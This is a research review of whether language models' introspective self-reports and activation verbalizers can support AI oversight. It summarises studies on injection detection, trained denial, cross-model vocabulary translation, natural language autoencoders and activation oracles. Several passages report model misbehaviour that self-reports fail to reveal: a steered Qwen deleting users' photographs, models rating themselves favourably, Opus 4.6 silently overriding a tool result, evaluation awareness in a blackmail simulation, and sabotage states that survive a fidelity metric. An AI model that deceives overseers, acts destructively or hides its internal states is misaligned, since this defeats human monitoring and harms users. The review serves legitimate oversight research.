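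In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a vector at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". A general bias towards yes, which could affect answers to a yes/no question, wouldn't help a model choose among the ten positions. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters identified the right position in 44–66% of trials, against 10% for guessing, although the test used only concepts that had done well in calibration. Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One group affects whether the model reports a position, and the other helps determine which position it reports.

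Finding a position may still be an easy task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a similar test with nine sentences, where guessing gives 11%. The probe located the injection 37% of the time in a network with random weights. Since a probe can partly recover the position even from an untrained network, a model's ability to report it doesn't suggest that the model could also report why it chose an answer. In the same paper, the fully pretrained OLMo 3 32B located 90% of injections made at layer 0 but only 38% at layer 6, so a failure at one layer doesn't show that a model is generally unable to report injections.

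### Trained denial

The ability to detect injections seems to come from the same stage of training that teaches models to deny having inner states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares successive checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Before preference optimization, the model claimed to detect an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. Afterwards, it almost never reported an injection that wasn't there and detected a moderate share of real ones, so its reports could be informative.

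But the default is too strong. When the researchers edited Gemma's activations to remove the direction that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar in Qwen, which denied nearly all injections even though its middle layers favoured the correct answer. The final layers weakened that signal. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and false alarms by 0.6 percentage points.

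Training against claims of inner states affects any comparison of self-reports between model families. Two models could detect an internal disturbance equally well but report it differently because one developer trained harder against such claims. The overseer would see one model reporting problems and the other reporting none, and might well prefer the second.

### A signal in the activations and none in the report

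In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether eight open models could detect changes to their own activations. The models came from seven families and had at most 15 billion parameters each. He gave each model ordinary benchmark questions, altered an activation at layer 16, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. For comparison, he ran the same questions with no alteration and with random alterations. He also asked a separate copy of the model that had no access to the altered activations.

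None of the models could distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was 0.5007, and by Ferrara's statistics, any advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral-7B reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 90% of unaltered ones. But a probe on the same activations identified the altered runs with 96% accuracy for Qwen and 75% for Mistral. After Ferrara fine-tuned an adapter for Qwen to report this kind of alteration, its reports were correct in all 200 test trials, so his test could have detected this ability if the models had it.

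The headline precision comes from only those two models. The comparison of all eight uses 508 pairs, and two of the eight models rarely gave an answer that the scoring program could read. Ferrara also tried three models with alterations at depths from layer 8 to layer 31, and they did no better. This matters because Rubin and colleagues found that results are sensitive to the layer, so a test at a single layer would be weak evidence. Ferrara's conclusion looks sound for models of this size, but it doesn't extend to the much larger models in which Lindsey, and separately Lederman and Mahowald, found some detection.

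Qwen always gave the same answer, but its confidence averaged 0.62 when Ferrara had altered its activations and 0.86 when he hadn't. Its confidence ratings therefore carried some information, separating the two cases with an AUROC of 0.65.

Ferrara's later study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, uses states that have names and consequences instead of arbitrary alterations. He added vectors for pain, sadness or fear while a model did a neutral task, then asked it in a new turn to choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. Qwen2.5-32B named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. In all 17,640 of its reports, the standard form of the model answered that nothing had changed. Keeping the vector active during the question, at about the strength other researchers had used to change behaviour, raised the naming rate to at most 1.9% in any model.

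The state was still present when the report began, and a probe at that point distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. The state also affected the model's behavior. Given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain vector and 16–29% with the sadness vector. An overseer relying on the model's self-report would have missed the state that was making it destructive.

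"Pain" may have been the wrong label. Under this vector, Llama wrote words like "guilty" and "worthless" but never a word for physical pain, so perhaps none of the five options fitted. But the models also failed to say that anything had changed, and that failure doesn't depend on the label. Trained denial doesn't fully explain the results either. Ferrara tested an adapter that other researchers had made to stop Qwen denying feelings. With the adapter, under one wording of the question, the 7-billion-parameter version reported a pattern without emotional character in at least 90% of trials, including those with no injection. Results were somewhat better for sadness and fear than for pain in some conditions. With the fear vector left on at the highest strength, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37% of reports about itself, against 8% when it judged a neutral passage by someone else.

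At that strength, models without an injection recognized pain in 15–79% of the answers written under the pain vector. So in most cases, an overseer would have learned more about the injected state by giving the transcript to another model than by asking the injected model.

### A shared theory of AI assistants

A model could have learned its standing tendencies, meaning what it usually does, even though no single activation needs to contain them. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models' descriptions of their own tendencies are specific to them. Their nine evaluations cover demographic bias, giving in to users, capability, cheating on tasks, misuse of tools, lying under pressure, two kinds of policy violation by agents, and harmful behaviour by agents with conflicting goals. They compared twelve entries. Six are small or medium models, and the other six are three frontier models (Claude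 Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each run with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Each evaluation has many conditions, such as the different exam subjects in the evaluation of giving in to users. Blandfort and Pawar correlated predicted and measured rates across conditions, then averaged the correlations over models and evaluations.

| Who makes the prediction, and about whom | Told only the type of situation | Shown the exact test questions |
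|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself (averaged) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The average of other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own self-description did. Part of that advantage could come from averaging, which removes noise from individual answers. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers separately with every model's behaviour, which avoids this problem. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The models did behave differently in ways they could have described, because on some of the agent evaluations almost all the measurable variation was specific to the model.

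Seeing their own past results helped models predict the remaining ones, with a correlation of 0.19, but an outside model given the same record reached 0.28. Frontier models were no better at direct self-report than smaller ones, although the data can't exclude a small improvement. The best predictor in the study was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated at 0.53 and didn't require asking any model for a prediction.

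The word "you" did have one clear effect, which was to make models rate themselves more favorably than AI agents in general. They put their own rate 15 percentage points lower on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, and put it higher on the capability test, where a high rate is good. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a statement such as "I would not" should not reassure anyone.

They also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in those records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly matched their behaviour before training. The improvement didn't carry over to other evaluations.

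Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, had more success with preferences that no model could guess from general knowledge. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictitious characters, each with random hidden weights for five attributes such as price and noise, but never trained it to state the weights. Early in training, its choices already followed the hidden weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it stated correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). By a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues then measured which parts of small adapters mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical. Researchers may therefore be able to check whether a report is grounded without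 reading it. However, the setting is very narrow, and smaller Qwen models never learned to report accurately.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a common picture of how AI assistants behave from text about AI assistants. This would also explain the stock adjectives that Claude, GPT and Gemini share. If so, agreement between models that use a common reporting vocabulary can be misleading. Three model families might fill in the same form in the same way because all three are describing a typical assistant. An overseer can check for this by swapping the reports. If Model A's report predicts Model B's behaviour as well as Model B's own report does, neither report contains anything specific to its model.

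### What belongs in an oversight report

A model's explanation of its behaviour belongs in the report once someone has changed the supposed cause and observed the effect, as Karvonen and colleagues did with misleading variable names. The explanation is only a hypothesis until the experiment provides evidence. This method works for any model family, whatever words its models use.

An oversight report should include a model's statements about its own tendencies only as forecasts, next to a measured rate or a note that nobody has measured one. Where measurement is impossible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking the model about AI agents in general instead of about itself, since the answer is at least as accurate and less flattering. An admission of bad behaviour deserves more attention than a denial because it goes against the usual bias toward flattering answers, although Blandfort and Pawar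 didn't test admissions separately.

The case for using untrained models' reports of their momentary states is weak. If a model says it has noticed something odd, that can justify checking its activations, provided the evaluator has measured how often that model raises false alarms. The model's name for the oddity adds little. Evaluators should record answers such as "nothing changed" or "I have no inner states" as missing data, because Qwen2.5-32B answered "nothing changed" in every trial, whatever Ferrara had injected.

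## When can one model's vocabulary be translated into another's, and how is the loss measured?

One model's self-reports can be translated into another's vocabulary only as far as the two vocabularies draw the same distinctions, and words that look alike in English may draw different ones. This limit applies even to fully grounded reports. To measure how much a translation loses, we first need to measure how much the original report conveys.

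### Fidelity in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a model could be in any of four equally likely states, an overseer needs two yes/no questions to find the right one, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. The general formula for the uncertainty, or entropy, of a state *S* is

*H*(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) · log₂ *p*(*s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of each possible state. The mutual information between the state and a report *R* is the average amount by which reading the report reduces that uncertainty:

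*I*(*S*; *R*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *R*)

The fidelity of a report is its mutual information with the model's state, which is the uncertainty about the state before reading the report minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. For example, four equally likely states amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. A report that narrows them to two equally likely states leaves 1 bit, so it carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information.

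By this measure, the reports in the injection experiments carry very little information. With injections on half the trials, Claude Opus 4.1's success rate of about 20%, with no false alarms, gives about 0.11 bits per trial out of a possible 1. Qwen2.5-32B always gave the same answer, so its reports carried 0 bits.

Mutual information ignores what the words ordinarily mean. A model that writes "calm" whenever it is conflicted and "conflicted" whenever it is calm has perfect fidelity, but an overseer who took it literally would always be wrong. Mutual information measures the most an overseer could learn after working out how this model uses its words.

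### The limits of a dictionary

Suppose a translator reads a model's native report, meaning the report in the model's own words, and picks a code from a shared list without looking at anything else. This makes a chain:

state → native report → shared code

The data processing inequality applies to any such chain. If *C* is the shared code, then

*I*(*S*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *R*)

The code can't carry more information about the state than the native report did, however capable the translator is, and it carries less if it drops anything the report revealed about the state. If the code contains a detail that the native report left open, the translator either guessed it or found it elsewhere, for example in the transcript. A translator who uses the transcript can exceed this limit, but the extra information comes from the transcript, not the self-report.

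Two vocabularies can also fail to match even when each is informative. In this made-up case, the four states are equally likely, and each model has two words:

| State | Conflicting instructions? | Short of time? | Model A's word | Model B's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | yes | yes | tension | strain |
| s2 | yes | no | tension | ease |
| s3 | no | yes | calm | strain |
| s4 | no | no | calm | ease |

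Each word narrows four states to two, so it carries 1 bit about the state. When Model A writes "tension", the state is equally likely to be s1, where Model B would write "strain", or s2, where it would write "ease". Model A's word therefore carries 0 bits about Model B's, even though an English reader would pair "tension" with "strain". Any dictionary between the two models will be right half the time, no better than chance.

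A method that reads the model's state directly can avoid this problem. If it can identify which of the four states Model A is in from its activations, it can supply both Model A's word and the one Model B would have used, which together carry 2 bits. This is the main theoretical argument for activation alignment over a dictionary. It assumes that Model A's activations contain the distinction about time that its vocabulary doesn't express, which is plausible because Ferrara's probes could distinguish pain from sadness in a model whose reports named neither. It also assumes that both models can be in the same four states, which depends on how similar their activation spaces are.

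Sometimes translation works in only one direction. If Model A had a separate word for each state and Model B used one word for several states, an overseer could translate Model A's reports into Model B's words without error, but would have to guess when translating back.

A shared code loses information when it merges two native words. Suppose Model A has four equally likely words, so each report carries 2 bits, and the shared code maps both s1 and s2 to "goal conflict". Half the time, the overseer sees "goal conflict" and has 1 bit of uncertainty about which word the model used, so the code carries 1.5 bits on average and loses 0.5. Keeping the native report next to the code would prevent this loss.

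The average loss in bits can be small even when the most important information is lost. If a model intends to sabotage one task in a thousand, merging that state with another loses at most about 0.011 bits per task on average. A reporting system could therefore omit every case of intended sabotage and still score close to perfect on fidelity. Evaluators should also measure how often the reports preserve each serious state.

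### Same state, different ratings

Two models can each have perfect fidelity and still give answers that an overseer can't compare. Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare test scores between groups of people, and they call the condition for a fair comparison measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines it, following earlier work by Mellenbergh, as

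*F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*)

Here *x* is a person's score, *w* is the hidden ability the test should measure, *v* is the person's group, and *F* is the distribution of scores. Among people with the same ability, the distribution of scores should not depend on group. For self-reports, *x* is the answer, *w* is the model's internal state, and *v* is the model that answers.

The condition can fail even for well-established tests. Meredith analysed twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, and got a fully satisfactory fit only by letting some scores differ between women and men with the same underlying abilities.

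Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a standard formula for the answer to a single question:

*X* = *α* + *λ* · *ξ* + *ε*

A model's answer is *α* + *λξ* + *ε*, where *ξ* is the hidden quantity, *α* is the baseline answer, *λ* is how strongly the answer responds to *ξ*, and *ε* is random noise. Suppose two models rate their own goal conflict from 0 to 10, and the true level, *ξ*, runs from 0 to 4. Without noise, Model A's rating is 1 + 2*ξ* and Model B's is 3 + 0.5*ξ*. When both are at level 4, Model A answers 9 and Model B answers 5, so Model A looks more conflicted. When both are at level 0, they answer 1 and 3, so Model B looks more conflicted. If the overseer reviews every rating of 6 or more, it will review Model A at level 2.5 and above but never review Model B. Both models still have perfect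 fidelity, because each rating identifies the true level exactly.

The overseer could still compare changes if only the baselines differed, but these models also differ in sensitivity, so a two-point rise means one level for Model A and four for Model B. A model with noisier ratings could also cross a review threshold more often than another model with the same average. Meredith points out a similar effect in selection, where equally qualified applicants have different chances when scores vary more in one group.

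An evaluator who knew *α* and *λ* for each model could convert one model's ratings into the other's. Estimating these parameters requires an independent way to set or measure the hidden state. AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists here because, as Sühr and colleagues note, they can intervene on their subjects directly. For example, steering could put a model into a roughly known state before it answers.

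Real models need to be tested for the condition. Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody should assume it holds, because developers fine-tune models to different degrees on different data. A successful test would also apply only to the groups it compared. Meredith warns that invariance between the sexes doesn't guarantee invariance once we also divide people by age. Similarly, a form that works equally well for Llama and Qwen might not work equally well for two sizes or versions of Llama.

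### Four kinds of loss

A shared reporting vocabulary can go wrong in four ways, and each needs its own check:

| Loss | What goes wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped detail | The code is correct but coarser than the native report | Compare mutual information before and after coding |
| Missing category | No code fits the state, so the answer is "other" or a wrong code | Put the model in known states that the list may not cover |
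| Shifted meaning | The same code stands for different states in different models | Put several models in the same state and compare their answers |
| Added claim | The code asserts something that was never in the state | Count how often the claim appears when the state is absent |

Ferrara's pain experiment may have had a missing category, if none of its five options fitted the injected state.

Mutual information is of little use for detecting shifted meanings or added claims. The two conflict ratings above had perfect fidelity but different meanings. A translator who added "and finds this distressing" to every report could mislead anyone who believed it, but the mutual information would stay the same because a phrase that appears every time provides no information about the state.

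### Rival translations

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no amount of behavioural evidence can single out one correct translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his best-known example, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is one there is the other. The linguist could point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the phrase the linguist takes to mean "is the same as" could mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a yes would fit both translations.

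*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares Quine's linguist to engineers trying to work out what a black-box model's terms refer to. The comparison suits self-reports. Model A's "tension" might mean "my goals conflict" or "this prompt contains conflicting instructions", and the two are usually true together. Asking the model to explain "tension" only produces more of its own words, which also need translating.

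Unlike Quine's linguist, overseers can create cases where only one of the two meanings applies. They can change the activations without changing the prompt, or the reverse, as Singh and colleagues did.

Quine would not have accepted this as a general solution. He held that rival translations would remain even if we knew every physical fact, and concluded that there is no fact about which one is right. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that more than one translation would still fit even after we had settled on a theory of everything else. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* takes the milder view that indeterminacy comes in degrees and is probably not very high.

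Overseers can mostly leave this dispute to philosophers. If two translations of "tension" agree on everything the model does under every possible intervention, the choice between them doesn't affect safety. Quine himself accepted that translation works in practice. The more pressing problem is that researchers have run few such interventions, so many rival translations still fit the results.

### When translation is guaranteed

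*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a model of the same environment. Their models make the same predictions about two parts of it but may use different hidden variables, or latents, to explain them. For example, the two parts could be separate regions of a container of gas, and Alice's latent could be the temperature. Alice wants a guarantee that knowing the value of Bob's latent is enough to work out the value of hers, whatever latent Bob uses.

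The theorem assumes that each agent's latent accounts for every connection between the two parts, so that once we know the latent, we learn nothing more about one part by observing the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either part alone is enough to determine it. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature comes close, because measuring either region gives nearly the same value, and once we know that value, we learn almost nothing about one region from the details of the other.

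The proof starts with Bob's latent, which accounts for every connection between the parts and so must contain any information they share. Alice can read her latent from either part, so it belongs to that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. In the other direction, Bob could use a full description of either part as his latent. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in either case only if each part determines it.

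The result also holds approximately, with a limit on the loss in bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and computes the median of each batch, which is in effect the side that came up more often. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's median. So someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median.

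By these conditions, a model's standing tendencies should be easier to translate than its momentary states. The rate at which a model abandons correct answers under pressure is like the bias of a coin. An overseer can estimate it from either half of a large set of conversations, and once the overseer knows the rate, one half provides little further information about the other. A momentary state may affect only a few tokens and leave no trace elsewhere, in which case it fails the redundancy condition.

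Real models may not meet the other conditions either. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but the predictions of model families trained on different data won't match exactly. The mediation condition is also hard to meet. A network tracks many things at once, so a single state such as "goal conflict" is unlikely to account for every connection between two parts of a transcript.

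The biggest difference between the two cases is that Alice and Bob describe the same gas, whereas each language model describes itself. The theorem therefore applies more directly to two overseers who describe one model than to two models that describe themselves. Even when every condition holds, the theorem proves only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents.

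### Teaching models new words

If no existing word fits a model's state, overseers could try adding one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that humans and machines have different concepts, and that familiar labels encourage researchers to see human concepts in a model. They accept that a long description might replace a new word, but consider it cumbersome and harder to combine with other words. Their method adds a word to the model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it, using examples of the answers the word should produce.

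The researchers used this method to capture Gemma's own standard for a good answer. Gemma, an open model from Google, scored several of its answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. That difference is modest, although Gemma gives most answers a 4. When they used the word to ask for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused. This revealed something about how Gemma judges answers, since refusals were often the ones it scored lowest.

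In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words in a small Gemma model for seven kinds of answer, including flattering, wrong and single-sentence ones. On average, the words moved Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and tested each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. Overseers could test translations the same way, by checking whether the translated term has the same effect as the original.

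Gemma's first synonym for each word moved its behaviour only 25% of the way, on average. Longer definitions, which a Gemini model wrote from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, moved it 83% of the way. That figure may overstate how well Gemma could explain the words. For the word that made Gemma overuse "like", the researchers suspect that Gemini noticed the habit in Gemma's answers instead of relying on its explanations.

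When asked for synonyms of the single-sentence word, Gemma listed "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to the researchers' questions cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same instruction cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4, even though Gemini had never been given the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models treat it as a request for brevity and people wouldn't.

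This is weak evidence that odd word senses carry over between model families. The researchers describe the experiment as informal, and it involves one word and two models from the same developer. "Lack" also suggests scarcity in ordinary English, so a model might shorten its answer for the same reason a puzzled person would. The strange phrasing alone doesn't explain Gemma's result, because "Give me a record answer" left the average at 42.8 sentences. The researchers report no such comparison for Gemini. A better test would try many machine-only synonyms and control words on Llama, Qwen, Claude and GPT.

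Gemma's explanation of the new word, that it was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", was also false, but the synonym given with it worked.

All these experiments used the new words as instructions. Hewitt and colleagues let the model read the words but not write them, whereas reporting requires the model to write the word that matches its state. Nobody has shown that a model which responds to "lack" would use it to describe itself.

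New words may still have one advantage over familiar ones, because models seem to make more use of a definition when the word is new. *KoAGE* (2026) asked models to identify how recent Korean words were formed, with and without a definition. The definition raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for words that appeared after the models' training data ended, but by only 3.3 points for older words. This task is very different from self-description, but the result suggests that a form that carefully defines "tension" might not change how each model already understands the word.

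## How can a model's activations be put into words?

An overseer can avoid relying on a target model's self-reports by having another model, called an activation verbalizer, read the target's activations and describe them in ordinary language. The verbalizer can pick up information that the target doesn't report, including secrets that researchers have trained the target to keep. But the verbalizer is a language model with its own vocabulary and knowledge, and many of the details it gives are false.

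### Rebuilding an activation from text

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so researchers can't train a verbalizer on right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got around this by rewarding a description if another model could use it to rebuild the activation. They call the system a natural language autoencoder:

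activation → description → rebuilt activation

They run the target model on some text, record its activation *h* at one layer for one token, and scale it to length 1. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer that *h* came from. It reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate, *ĥ*. The error is the squared distance between the two:

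‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error, without changing the target.

Researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing the mean, and an FVE of 1 means its reconstructions are perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report final values of 0.6–0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this measure compares vectors, not claims. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of a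 description is true.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

A fresh copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer first needs example descriptions to learn from. To get them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce that list from the activation at the cut-off point. This first stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

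Opus 4.5 used only the text, not activations, to guess what a model might be thinking, and its prompt suggested what to look for, such as grammatical constraints, genre and narrative momentum. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They also found that Opus 4.5's style of short paragraphs with bold topic headings persisted through the rest of training.

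Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested how much else persists. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and altered the starting descriptions. When they ended every description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, training on reconstruction removed that sentence within 100 steps. Because the sentence was the same every time, it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

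False descriptions proved much harder to remove. Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write statements that were related to the text but untrue, and compared the resulting autoencoder with a normal one:

| Starting descriptions | Final FVE | True claims before reconstruction training | True claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

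The two autoencoders rebuilt activations about equally well from very different claims. For one passage about strength training, the normal verbalizer described marketing for rehabilitation exercise and the other described a book. Both correctly gave the last, cut-off word, "exer". Zhang and Turner suspect that such details account for much of the reconstruction quality, because Claude usually quoted the end of the text correctly even when told to write falsehoods. When they kept only the last paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, the FVE still reached 0.67.

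The Opus 4.6 verbalizer makes far more true claims than the one for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, but has a lower FVE (0.61). A higher FVE therefore doesn't mean that a verbalizer is more truthful.

### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these descriptions to investigate Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. These examples are good confirmation because the training data is independent of the verbalizer.

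In another case, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, and a rigged tool returned 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on its own answer. A separate method, which traces the internal features that influence an output, supported this account.

The researchers also looked for evaluation awareness, the model's suspicion that it is being tested. They had the verbalizer describe 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that they flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Opus 4.6 never said it suspected a test there. They flagged 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in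 real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

These rates are useful mainly for comparing one test with another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the 50-token rule arbitrary, and it can miss obvious cases. In a simulation that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote down its suspicions in more responses than the rule flagged, apparently because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage.

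### False details

The same paper reports that the verbalizer often invents details about the text. Given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Zhang and Turner cite figures for Opus 4.6 showing that the verbalizer's claims were correct 64% of the time for a text's theme, 28% for named entities and 24% for finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

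An overseer can check claims about the text by reading it, but not claims about the model's thinking, which are the ones that matter for oversight. The 64% figure may not apply to those claims.

More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four open-model autoencoders that Anthropic released, the text didn't support 76–93% of the verbalizer's claims. That range probably overstates how many claims were false, because a correct claim about the model's thinking would also count as unsupported if the text didn't mention it.

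The descriptions were still informative. Another model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 97–99% of the time. Outsiders can try two of these verbalizers on the website Neuronpedia. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published on the same site, Lin and Chanin (2026) name confabulation as a significant shortcoming and invite researchers to build benchmarks that are hard to game.

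### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions instead of writing a free description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built them by training adapters on copies of the target model. To ask a question about three activations from layer 18, they write a prompt such as

Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

As the oracle processes the three question marks, the researchers add one of the target's activations, *v*, to each of its own activations, *h*, after scaling *v* to the same length:

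*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The oracle then answers in text. About a million training examples came from three kinds of task:

- **Questions about hidden instructions.** The target chats under an instruction such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the assistant's tone or role.
- **Classification.** The oracle answers yes/no questions about a text, for example whether a statement is true.
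- **Context prediction.** The oracle writes up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. Any text can supply examples, so nobody has to label them.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, they scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks.

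Oracles' answers rarely show when they are guesses. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026), four oracles were right on 17–65% of samples. For free-text answers, the most reliable sign of confidence was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to reduce made-up and vague answers with better training, and described the gains in capability as marginal.

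The wording of a question also affects the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. If an overseer asks "Is the model under tension?", the question supplies the word "tension", so the oracle can give a plausible answer without using any information from the activation.

### Whose knowledge is it?

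In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) question whether verbalizers reveal anything about the target model beyond its input. Suppose the input mentions Japan and the verbalizer outputs "yen" when prompted for the currency. It may have recovered the word "Japan" from the activations and supplied "yen" from its own knowledge.

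They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B as both target and verbalizer, using the method behind the oracles' questions about hidden instructions. On six sets of factual questions, the trained verbalizer averaged 64%. The ordinary model also averaged 64% when given the input text instead of the activations. The researchers then trained another model to recover the input from the activations, which it did almost word for word. Answering from the recovered text also gave about 64%. A verbalizer can therefore do well on these questions by recovering only the input text from the activations.

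In a more direct test, they fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people, gave the target only "My name is" and a name, and asked the verbalizer about that person. When the biographies fitted stereotypes, with Mohammad Aziz coming from Pakistan, for example, the verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts, so that he came from France, its accuracy fell to 3%, and 94% of its answers matched the stereotyped country. With made-up names and countries such as "Veloria", its accuracy was 0%, although the target correctly completed sentences about those countries 86% of the time.

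Li and colleagues also reversed the test by teaching made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The verbalizer still gave those facts in 12–45% of its answers, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses.

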